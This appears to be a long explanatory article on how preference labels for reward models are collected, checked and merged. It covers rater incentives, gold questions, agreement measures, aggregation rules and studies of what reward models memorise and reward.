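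Liu, Wang and colleagues show that under a linear contract, the firm's loss compared with perfect observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about a quarter of its size, while under a bonus contract it would fall to a little under half. These rates hold for large n, so they don't settle which contract is cheaper with 20 checks. They also depend on raters disliking risk. If raters cared only about average pay and the firm could set wages freely, a linear contract would do as well as perfect observation with any number of checks. Neither paper measures how much real raters mind risk.

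### Choosing gold questions

According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, a good gold question has one clearly correct answer and looks like ordinary work. Failing a question on which careful people split evenly is no sign of carelessness, and raters who can recognise the gold questions can read only those and guess the rest. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since raters can game a small set more easily.

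To find candidates, they run an existing reward model over the pairs and select those where it predicts the preferred answer with the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they tried, a public reward model's predictions matched the recorded labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They suggest that experts then remove unsuitable pairs.

Removing bad gold questions matters because a reward model can be confident about a shared bias. Anthropic's reward models, for example, strongly preferred a fluent but wrong answer about US elections. A firm that chose gold questions by the model's confidence could test raters on that pair with the wrong answer marked correct, and raters who spotted the error would lose their bonus.

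The team tested the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each person was told to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like ordinary pairs. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select for the bonus. With the ordinary-looking questions, people who passed chose the expected answer on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

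Both kinds of question picked out more accurate raters, and the ordinary-looking kind did so by a wider margin, 11.1 points compared with 7.0. That 4.1-point gap could easily be chance, because with 45 people per group and seven pairs each, its standard error is at least 5 points. "Accurate" here means agreeing with earlier labels on pairs that were already easy for a reward model. Since everyone was offered the bonus, the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

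In one instructed question, the user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the added line told raters to select the response that explained how. A rater who ignored that line and followed the safety guideline would have failed the check. Gold questions catch random clicking and some misreadings of the guidelines. They miss any mistake that the rater shares with whoever wrote the answer key, and they reward raters for giving the answer the firm expects.

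### The vendor's own contract

Both papers leave out the vendor. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of intermediary for crowdsourcing platforms in general. The buyer, who sees only the outcome, offers the platform a share of the value of the finished task, and the platform then decides how to choose and pay a worker.

In their example, a task is worth 4 to the buyer if it succeeds, and either of two workers would succeed half the time. Each worker's cost is between 0 and 1. The task is worth 2 on average, which is more than either worker's cost, so someone should always do it. But if the buyer offers the platform half the value, the platform maximises its profit by paying a worker no more than 0.5, so one time in four neither worker will accept. The buyer's best contract earns it 0.77 on average, compared with 1.33 if it could hire the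 workers directly, a loss of 42%. Under standard assumptions about workers' costs, the loss approaches zero as the pool of workers grows, so it is likely to be a smaller problem for a firm hiring generalists than for one hiring from a small pool of specialists, such as dermatologists.

This model is also incomplete, because it assumes that workers have no hidden effort. A firm buying preference labels faces both a vendor with hidden methods and raters with hidden effort, and the two models can't just be added together. If the firm in the bonus example pays $87 per 100 labels to make care worthwhile but the vendor passes on only half, raters will do better by coasting, and the firm will have paid for an incentive that has no effect. A time limit too short for careful reading would also make the bonus ineffective.

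If the firm rejects batches that score badly on gold questions, the vendor can train its raters better or drop some of them. It can also tell raters what kind of answer passes, which could raise the score without any more careful reading.

### Agreement among raters

Inter-rater agreement needs no answer key. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two raters who judged the same pair made the same choice. Some of those matches would happen by chance, so analysts often report Cohen's kappa:

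kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose raters agree 73% of the time and pick the left answer half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46. A firm that shows answers in random order can expect roughly this split. If it always put its new model's answer on the left and raters picked the left 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16.

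A kappa of 0.46 could come from a batch in which 84% of raters prefer the same answer on each pair, or from one in which everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and guesses on the other 54%. For comparison, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) had academics record how research papers describe their human labelling, which often meant looking up a stated fact. Before settling their differences, they reached 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that 0.46 isn't a bad score for a matter of taste.

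Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025, and found that the papers often didn't report agreement scores or explain how disagreements were settled.

Low agreement between raters can mean that the guidelines are confusing, that some raters are clicking at random, or that neither answer is clearly better. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are good, since kappa would be 1 if every rater always picked the longer answer.

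Paying raters for agreement can make this worse. In a hypothetical batch of pairs like the two ibuprofen answers, 60% of raters reading carefully would choose A, the accurate answer, and 40% would choose B, the longer one. If they then learned that their colleagues tend to prefer longer answers, and half of those who prefer A switched to B to protect their scores, 30% would choose A and 70% would choose B. Raw agreement would rise from 52% to 58% and kappa from 0.04 to 0.16, so the vendor's quality report would improve even though most raters would now choose the answer with the false claim about blood pressure. A reward model that matched the votes would go from scoring A 0.41 higher to scoring B 0.85 higher.

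### Reviewers and the clock

In a reviewer pass, a senior rater or a member of the firm's staff inspects a sample of each rater's work. This catches clear failures, such as when a rater contradicts the guidelines or overlooks a factual error, but it works badly when the choice between answers is close. If 90% of careful people prefer the same answer, a careful rater and a careful reviewer will match 82% of the time, while a rater who guesses will match the reviewer 50% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, the careful rater will match 52% of the time and be almost impossible to tell from the one who guesses.

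Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many labels a reviewer would have to inspect to tell an attentive rater from a less attentive one. The estimate was roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of four public datasets, and far lower on the fourth, where most pairs of answers had a clear winner. These are best-case figures because they assume the reviewer knows what share of people prefer each answer. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, the reviewer might have to redo a few hundred. The researchers point out that a firm that could afford this could have its expert reviewers do the labelling instead, but would then need someone to check them.

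Settling differences properly is also expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people code each paper, discuss their disagreements and call in a third person if necessary. They put the cost at about €6,300 for 72 labelling tasks, or nearly €90 each, though each task had up to 26 details to record. A vendor will want something faster, but a reviewer who sees the rater's choice first and is paid by the item has little reason to overturn it. The rater also learns what the reviewer likes, and has a reason to choose it even when she thinks the other answer is better.

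Time tracking catches raters who submit a label seconds after opening the task and those who bill for hours they didn't work. But a rater who picks the longer answer in ten seconds and then looks at her phone for four minutes leaves the same log as one who spent that time looking up ibuprofen to check the answers. If the vendor also flags slow work, as the target times in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey suggest some do, raters who take the time to look up a drug risk being flagged.

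### Removing raters from the pool

Vendors and firms use these checks to decide who gets more work as well as who gets a bonus. Like a bonus, the possibility of removal ties a rater's income to the checks, but the stakes are much higher because she could lose all her future income from the project.

A test of 20 gold questions with a pass mark of 15 screens applicants fairly well. That pass mark is 75%, which OpenAI used as a soft cutoff when screening contractors for InstructGPT. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 700 agree with the firm 85% of the time and 300 agree 65% of the time. About 653 of the 700 will pass (93%), along with about 74 of the 300 (25%). The low-agreement raters make up 30% of applicants but about 10% of those who pass.

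But 65% agreement can have different causes. One applicant coasts, as in the bonus example, while another reads every pair closely. Of the 20 gold questions, 12 depend on facts, and the careful applicant gets 95% of those right. The other eight depend on taste, such as whether a short answer is better than a thorough one. Her taste differs from the firm's, so she matches its answer on only 20% of those. Her expected score is 11.4 + 1.6 = 13 out of 20, the same as the coasting rater's, but she is less likely to pass (13% compared with 25%) because her score depends less on luck.

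If the firm wants raters to extend its own judgement, in Coyne's sense, it has good reason to reject both, but if it wants to know what the public thinks, it loses a careful rater's opinion by doing so.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how often removing suspected spammers removes the wrong people. It used safety ratings from 123 people and a survey of 207 crowdworkers. Earlier quality checks had marked 19 people in the first dataset and 40 in the second as spammers. The study ranked everyone by three measures and removed the lowest scorers. The measures were average kappa with other raters; MACE, a statistical estimate of each rater's competence; and CrowdTruth, which scores agreement with some allowance for ambiguous items.

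The filters identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. In the crowdworker survey, they never did better than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% moved the average label away from the genuine raters' average, often because the filters removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Most spammers looked like other raters. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but agreement filters work best against random clicking. A rater who always gives the most popular answer can score well on agreement.

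Neither dataset compares chatbot answers, and the spam labels may contain mistakes. The results are still a warning to vendors that routinely cut their lowest-scoring tenth of raters, and to firms that assume careless raters choose at random, as both papers by Liu's team do. An agreement filter, like a filter for inconsistent raters, can shift the average opinion of the remaining raters before anyone decides how to merge their labels.

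According to *NUTMEG* (2025), standard models can make groups of raters who disagree systematically look like bad raters. Its statistical method can reduce this problem by allowing for such groups. In simulations, the method could separate genuine disagreement from spam, but some items had too few minority raters to tell the two apart. It doesn't help with a dissenter who belongs to no identifiable group.

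### Telling dissenters from careless raters

The most direct remedy is to use only factual gold questions. If all 20 were factual, the careful dissenter in the example would pass more than 99% of the time, while a coasting rater who still matched 65% would pass 25% of the time, as before. But somebody who knows the subject has to write the questions, verify the answers and replace them once they circulate among raters. Factual questions also don't test whether a rater follows the firm's style rules. The firm can test style separately and report two scores, so that a rater who disagrees about length isn't mistaken for one who doesn't know about medicines.

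Showing raters the same pair twice checks their consistency without an answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues favour this over expert review when pairs are close, because a rater can disagree with everyone else and still be consistent. If careful raters made the same choice on 95% of repeats, they would be well above guessers, who would do so on 50%. Real raters may be much less consistent, and the 68% self-agreement in Memory-Aware Reward Modeling would put careful raters much closer to guessers. Swapping the two answers between showings would expose someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who always picks the longer answer. Each repeat also costs as much as a new label and adds no new pair to the training data.

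Written reasons can help distinguish careful raters from careless ones when their scores don't. A careful rater who chose answer B might explain that the patient needs a dosing schedule and will find the warning on the packet, while a careless one might write "more detailed". But a minute of writing makes a four-minute comparison 25% longer, and somebody has to read the reasons. Raters can also have a chatbot write a plausible reason, and as the swapped-choice experiment showed, people will sometimes sincerely justify an answer they rejected.

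The firm can spend less by asking for reasons only from people it is about to remove, and only on the gold questions they missed. In the selection example, that means about 273 of the 1,000 applicants. If each explained eight answers at a minute apiece, the firm would pay for about 36 hours of writing, plus the reading time. That money is wasted unless the people who read the explanations can correct the answer key.

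## Combining labels that disagree

Raters who pass every check still disagree, so a firm that buys several labels per pair needs a rule for combining them into training data. The same five labels can put answer A ahead under one rule and answer B ahead under another.

### What six rules do with one split

Suppose five raters compare the two ibuprofen answers on NVIDIA's scale, which runs from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better) and has no zero. Three raters miss the false claim about blood pressure, find B slightly better and record 1. The other two notice the claim and record −3. The table shows the result of applying six rules to these scores. Its last column assumes that the firm applies the rule to many similar pairs, that each rater independently has a 60% chance of missing the claim, and that the reward model matches the resulting labels exactly.

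| Rule | Result for this pair | Lead in reward score over many such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one rater | B with a 60% chance, otherwise A | B by 0.41 |
| Majority vote | B | B by 0.77 |
| Average the scores | A (the average is −0.6, which rounds to −1) | A by 2.14 |
| Keep unanimous pairs only | No label | B by 2.03, from 9% of the pairs |
| Drop outliers and average the three closest scores | B | B by 0.77 |
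| Keep every label | Three labels for B and two for A | B by 0.41 |

Asking one rater and keeping every label lead to the same score on average, because 60% of the labels favour B either way. For the price of five labels on each of 200 pairs, a firm could get one label on each of 1,000 pairs and cover many more prompts, but it couldn't see where raters disagree.

Majority vote exaggerates the split between raters. When each rater has a 60% chance of choosing B, a majority of five chooses it 68% of the time. This is useful if the minority labels are mistakes, but here it trains the reward model to favour the wrong answer more strongly. Keeping only the pairs on which all five raters agree exaggerates the split further, since B is chosen in 88% of the remaining pairs.

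Averaging puts A first because it takes account of how strongly raters feel, and two scores of −3 outweigh three scores of 1. This works well here because the strong scores come from the raters who noticed the error, but averaging would give the same influence to a careless rater who always uses the ends of the scale. Dropping outliers puts B first. The three scores closest together all favour B, so the rule deletes the labels of the two raters who read most carefully.

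Even a firm that keeps every label ends up with one score per answer, and training the policy can erase the minority's influence. Suppose a policy at first writes A and B equally often, and the penalty λ for moving away from that starting point is 0.1. In the ideal case described earlier, B's lead of 0.41 in score makes the trained policy write B 98% of the time.

### How NVIDIA merged its labels

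NVIDIA has documented its rules for handling disagreement across three related datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US raters from Scale AI scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra pair.

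NVIDIA kept the three scores for each sample that were closest to each other. Its vendor, Scale AI, had people review every annotation at least twice and removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with the others. Finally, NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. In total, the two companies discarded about half of all the annotations.

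Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after the last step. These figures are weighted kappa scores, which penalise large differences more than small ones. The team was also clarifying its guidelines and removing raters during collection, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase in that period came from raters judging more alike.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) then released direct comparisons of the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five raters compared each pair on the scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie because the team wanted them to look harder for differences. The team averaged the three closest scores and rounded the result, but dropped the 10% of pairs where those three scores were more than 2 points apart. For example, a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped, because its three closest scores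 (−1, 2 and 3) span 4 points.

NVIDIA dropped another 22% of the pairs because their average score rounded to zero. The average of −1, −1 and 1 rounds to zero, for example, although a majority vote would have picked the first answer. NVIDIA had not let raters call a tie, but rounding the average turned many of their narrow splits into ties. The remaining 7,118 pairs had a weighted kappa of 0.878, up from 0.489 in the raw data.

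Much of that increase would occur even if the raters were guessing. If three people picked scores at random and the firm kept only the pairs where all three scores were within 2 points of each other, the remaining labels would have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. The weighted kappa before filtering is a much better guide to how much raters agree, because it would be near zero for random scores.

The effect of the 2-point limit also depends on how many raters a pair has. With five raters, the limit can never remove a pair, because at least three of them must favour the same answer, and three scores on the same side are at most 2 points apart. A contested pair may therefore stay in the data only because the vendor assigned more people to it.

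For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used the same method on a much larger scale and also removed any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer. They say a wide gap among the three closest scores suggests that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. These causes need different responses, because a firm can correct an oversight by showing raters what they missed. The team released the pairs whose scores averaged zero but did not train its reward models on them.

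Dropping those pairs removes a larger share of the labels in languages other than English. The averages from Translated's raters clustered around zero, while Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer clearly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier and produced answers of more equal quality.

An average also shows how strong the preference was, and training can use that information. HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied each pair's loss by its preference strength, so a pair with an average of 3 counted as much as three pairs with an average of 1. This raised the reward model's score on the RewardBench test from 91.5 to 92.7. The gain is small and comes from one test, but it suggests that developers lose useful information when they keep only which answer raters preferred.

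### Ali and colleagues' experiment

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for combining labels by training a model on each, which NVIDIA did not do. The researchers recruited 1,095 people, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person read five prompts, each with one answer, and rated the answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

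This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. All the prompts were related to gender. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. On average 3.1 people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

Some of the differences were associated with demographics. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity and 21% lower odds for stereotypical bias. Conservatives had 28% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for sensitivity and 27% higher odds for emotional awareness. Black participants' odds were 58% and 44% higher than White participants' on the same two measures. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness.

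An 18% reduction in odds is smaller than it sounds. If half of women called an answer toxic, it would mean that 45% of men did. People within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group the researchers used for training, and it was 0.38 for both women and men.

The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. They mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored their answers for toxicity and emotional awareness from 0 to 1. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.

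Training on one group's ratings changed the models slightly. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Liberals had rated emotional awareness more harshly, so they may have given high ratings only to the most attentive answers. The difference may also arise because GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to liberals' ratings.

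The rule for handling disagreement had a larger effect. Compared with the untrained models, toxicity changed as follows:

| Rule | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement is a safety signal that majority vote suppresses. They also found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than the same ratings collapsed to two options, and that DPO worked much better than GRPO, another training method.

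The amount of data could explain part of the 53%. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many ratings as any rule that leaves one per answer, and the paper does not describe equalising the sizes of the datasets. At most about 260 answers had unanimous toxicity ratings, so the poor result for the rule requiring unanimity may be weak evidence about the value of consensus.

Averaging and majority vote are easier to compare because both leave one rating per answer, and averaging reduced toxicity about 45% more. But majority vote was at a disadvantage because, with around three raters and five possible ratings, an answer often has no most common rating, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This may be why majority vote did barely better than picking one rater. Three people choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so the 53% may not apply to ordinary preference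 labels.

The experiment is also narrow, covering one subject, fairly small models that mostly had little or no safety training, and a method that skips the reward model. It doesn't show that lower toxicity means better representation of the minority, because nobody asked the dissenting raters whether they preferred the resulting models. The safest conclusion is that the rule for combining labels can noticeably change a trained model, and that a firm ought to test it instead of accepting the vendor's default.

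### Fitting one score to people who want different things

If every label is kept, training a reward model with Bradley-Terry combines them by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against all the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that this still holds when the data omits something that affects people's choices, such as who they are. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a flexible model and an equal number of comparisons for every pair.

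The ibuprofen example shows why this matters if we add a third answer. X is the short, accurate answer. Y is half a page long and accurate. Z is Y plus the false claim about blood pressure. Everyone notices the claim, but 60% of people want a short answer and rank X over Y over Z, while 40% want a long one and rank Y over Z over X.

| | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
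| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers X to both Y and Z, yet Y has the highest average win rate because it wins every comparison with Z. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores put Y about 0.31 above X and Z about 1.24 below X. With these scores, the reward model would predict that 58% of people prefer Y to X, when only 40% do. If Z were removed, X would win with 60% of the votes.

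Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Adding Z, a faulty long answer that nobody ranks first, moved Y to the top. Adding W, a faulty short answer, would return X to the top. If the first group ranked the answers X, W, Y, Z from best to worst and the second ranked them Y, Z, X, W, X would have an average win rate of 0.73 and Y would have 0.60.

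In practice the commissioning firm makes this choice when it decides which models write the answers. Most datasets have only two answers per prompt, so X, Y and Z would rarely appear together for the same prompt. But a reward model pools similar pairs from different prompts, and if the firm's weaker models mostly write long, faulty answers, good long answers will easily win many comparisons.

Raters can exploit the same weakness. If the 60% who want a short answer pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, Z's would rise to 0.5, and X would win with 0.6. They would have to endorse a medical claim they know to be false. Paid raters who never see the other labels have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

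Counting wins also ignores how much an answer matters to people. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from wealthy families. Wealthy users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are wealthy and each loses 1 point of benefit from the information, while the other 20% each gain 20 points, the average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But the answer with the information loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than the answer without it.

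The paper also proves that no method using only who preferred what can always avoid this problem, because the choices don't show how large the gains and losses are. Asking raters how strongly they feel helps, provided they use the scale in similar ways.

The ranking does match average benefit when whatever the data leaves out affects every answer like random noise of the same kind and size. Careless mistakes and passing moods may come close to this, but differences in income, politics or taste usually don't, because they matter a lot for some answers and hardly at all for others.

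A firm can at least look for such differences with the method proposed in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. An answer that divides people gets a wide range. The researchers tested the method on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks in Anthropic's 2022 data. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. That share fell to 53% when the researchers mixed the two, because the method had detected a conflict that the mixed dataset didn't record.

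The researchers also made the reward model more cautious by ranking answers by the bottom of their range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The cautious ranking reduced this to 13.4% in one version of the method and 20.3% in the other, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by about 2 points. The conflict in the data came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect differences in values among raters who had the same instructions.

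In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer method that lets the strength of preferences vary. Standard DPO treats every label as equally decisive, but their model learns a spread of strengths from the choices alone. The method outperformed standard DPO by 11.2 points on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also found that averages could hide poor results for small groups, since models trained with standard DPO tended to fit the choices of less common education groups less well. The method has been tested only on two small models. It also varies only how decisive people are, so it would not represent the 40% who want a long answer as a group with the opposite preference.

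### When to settle a disagreement

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They accept that firms should reduce errors, such as misread instructions, by training labellers better and writing clearer guidelines. The remaining disagreement reflects ambiguous tasks and people's differing values, and the researchers think firms should neither expect nor try to remove it.

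Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref datasets, which found disagreement in over 30% of the examples and attributed less than a quarter of it to pure error. If that is typical, a rule that treats every minority label as a mistake would misclassify most of them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling error from legitimate disagreement is hard in practice, and that preserving disagreement costs more.

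One reason to resolve disagreement is that a chatbot has to give some answer. Another is that noisy labels can leave a reward model with little to learn. In the HelpSteer2 project, NVIDIA trained the same base model on four datasets and tested it on pairs made up of a good answer and a slightly better one. The model chose correctly 80.3% of the time after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 59.7% after the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer, and 54.6% after Anthropic's 2022 data. NVIDIA credits the quality of its labels, but the datasets also differed in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

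Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different questions. Whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure is a factual question, and a firm gains nothing by teaching its reward model that 60% of raters got it wrong. But voting is a poor way to settle it. In the running example, majority vote, outlier removal and unanimous pairs all favoured the false answer. A pharmacist's check would cost less than four more votes from people who don't know, and be more likely to be right. The firm can then correct the label whatever the vote was.

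There is no correct answer to whether a reply about a sore back should be three sentences or half a page, so merging the votes means choosing whose taste to follow. If the raters serve as evidence of what the public likes, in Coyne's sense, the firm should keep the 60/40 split. It might use the split to offer both lengths or to ask users which they prefer.

When one label covers both accuracy and style, no merging rule can treat both properly, which is another reason to collect a separate label for each.

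For cases that need a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest following the courts, which issue a binding majority ruling but publish the dissent. For preference data, that means training on the merged label while storing each rater's original one. NVIDIA at first published only average scores for HelpSteer2 and later added the individual ratings. A firm that receives only merged labels from its vendor can't later combine the ratings differently or check whether the outvoted raters had noticed something the majority missed.

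## Which parts of the chain show up in the reward model

Raters can influence a reward model through their choices even when the training data doesn't identify them, and the commissioning firm can influence it by choosing which answers they compare. Researchers have found clear traces in reward models of what the answers looked like and which model wrote them, but fainter traces of who judged them. No study covered here isolates the effect of a vendor.

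### What a reward model has to memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's prediction about a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They used PRISM and the English-language part of Community Alignment, two public datasets in which people judged answers in their own conversations with chatbots. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, each on a random subset of the data. Each person's labels appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. For every pair, the researchers calculated the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the person's actual choice, and the same average for the models not trained on it. The pair's memorisation score is the difference between the two averages.

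Suppose a rater picks the long ibuprofen answer. Reward models trained on that pair give the choice a probability of 0.90, and those trained without it give 0.85. The score is the difference, 0.05, which is small because the models could predict the choice from other people's labels. If another rater picks the short answer and the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.30, the score is 0.60. The models had to memorise that choice because it went against what they had learned from the other labels.

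The researchers then described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, its tone and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' information about the raters and models, and looked for the features that best predicted memorisation. Together, the features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation scores on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

In PRISM, the best predictor was which of 21 chatbots had written each answer. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, but they could detect differences in style, and they gave higher scores to the chatbots that people generally liked. When a person rejected an answer from one of these chatbots, the reward models often failed to predict the rejection and had to memorise it as an exception. Some of this is reasonable, since some chatbots write better answers. But if a firm has raters compare a strong model with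 a weak one, its reward model may learn to recognise the strong model's style instead of evaluating the answer's content.

On pairs they hadn't trained on, the reward models also heavily favoured longer or more complex answers, and they had to memorise cases where a person chose the shorter one. They predicted that people would choose answers that did what the user asked, and had to memorise cases where a person chose a refusal. A careful rater who picks the three-sentence answer about ibuprofen may therefore change how the model scores that pair but have little effect on how it scores other long answers.

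Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models became most confident about pairs on which people had a strong preference, although memorising the close cases would have benefited the models more. With PRISM, this was partly due to the training method, which took account of how strongly people preferred one answer. The same pattern appeared with Community Alignment, where the training method did not do this, but the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several people had judged.

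The researchers deliberately trained for longer than was best for accuracy, which probably increased memorisation. By the end of training, accuracy on new pairs had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A smaller run on PRISM with a model three times the size gave similar results.

### The second recruitment wave

One model wrote all the answers in the Community Alignment dataset, so the reward models had no differences between chatbots to learn. Information about the rater became the second-best predictor of memorisation, after strength of preference. Most of its effect came from raters who had not studied beyond secondary school. The reward models were much worse at predicting these raters' choices when they hadn't trained on those choices.

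Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's command of English or in the topics it discussed. Almost all of its members, however, had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues added to bring in more people with less education. That wave supplied about 13% of the people in the English data, but roughly nine in ten of those with at most a secondary education.

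The reward models had no access to anyone's education or recruitment wave, so they could only have picked up either one through people's prompts and choices. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models were memorising this trait of the raters, but their results suggest, more narrowly, that the models memorised the second-wave raters' labels pair by pair. When the researchers left one of these raters out of training, most of the others from the second wave stayed in. If the models had learned to recognise the group and what it liked, they should have predicted the missing person's choices fairly well, but they did not.

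That could have happened because people in the second wave had more varied tastes, or because they shared a preference that could not be inferred from their prompts. Careless clicking would produce the same result. A reward model can predict a random choice only half the time, but it can learn the recorded answer if it trains on the pair for long enough.

The finding suggests that a change in recruitment can coincide with a change in how well a reward model predicts people's choices, even when the training data doesn't record who they are. It doesn't prove that vendors have an effect. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so either could be responsible, and the waves may also have differed in pay, instructions or date. Verhoeven and colleagues add that Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they recruited people, so it is unclear whether the second wave came through a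 different vendor.

To isolate a vendor's effect, a firm would have to send the same pairs and guidelines to two vendors at the same time, with raters of similar backgrounds, and train a reward model on each set of labels. It would also need to train models on random halves of one vendor's labels, to see how much two models differ by chance.

### What different datasets reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the labels rather than in a trained reward model. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data down into a few features, to represent each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model described the features in words, and the researchers kept only the descriptions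 that matched new examples. Finally, they estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. The table shows examples from four of them, with changes in the chance of winning given in percentage points. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a public website where visitors compare chatbots.

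| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14); asserting a definite opinion (−8) |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
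| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

Reddit users, whose votes make up another of the datasets, favoured jokes and informal language, while the raters for PRISM and Anthropic's data scored both lower. A firm that pools such datasets may be training its reward model on contradictory preferences.

These contrasts reflect the answers being compared as well as the raters. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values and then compare answers. PRISM's answers on subjects such as abortion often differed in whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's, which the researchers had generated to reflect different values, differed more in the content of their advice.

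Even a strong preference can be misleading. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the penalty on sustainability, since three-quarters of the people in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues found that the answers tended to mention sustainability when it had little to do with the prompt. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject in general, including for users who ask about it.

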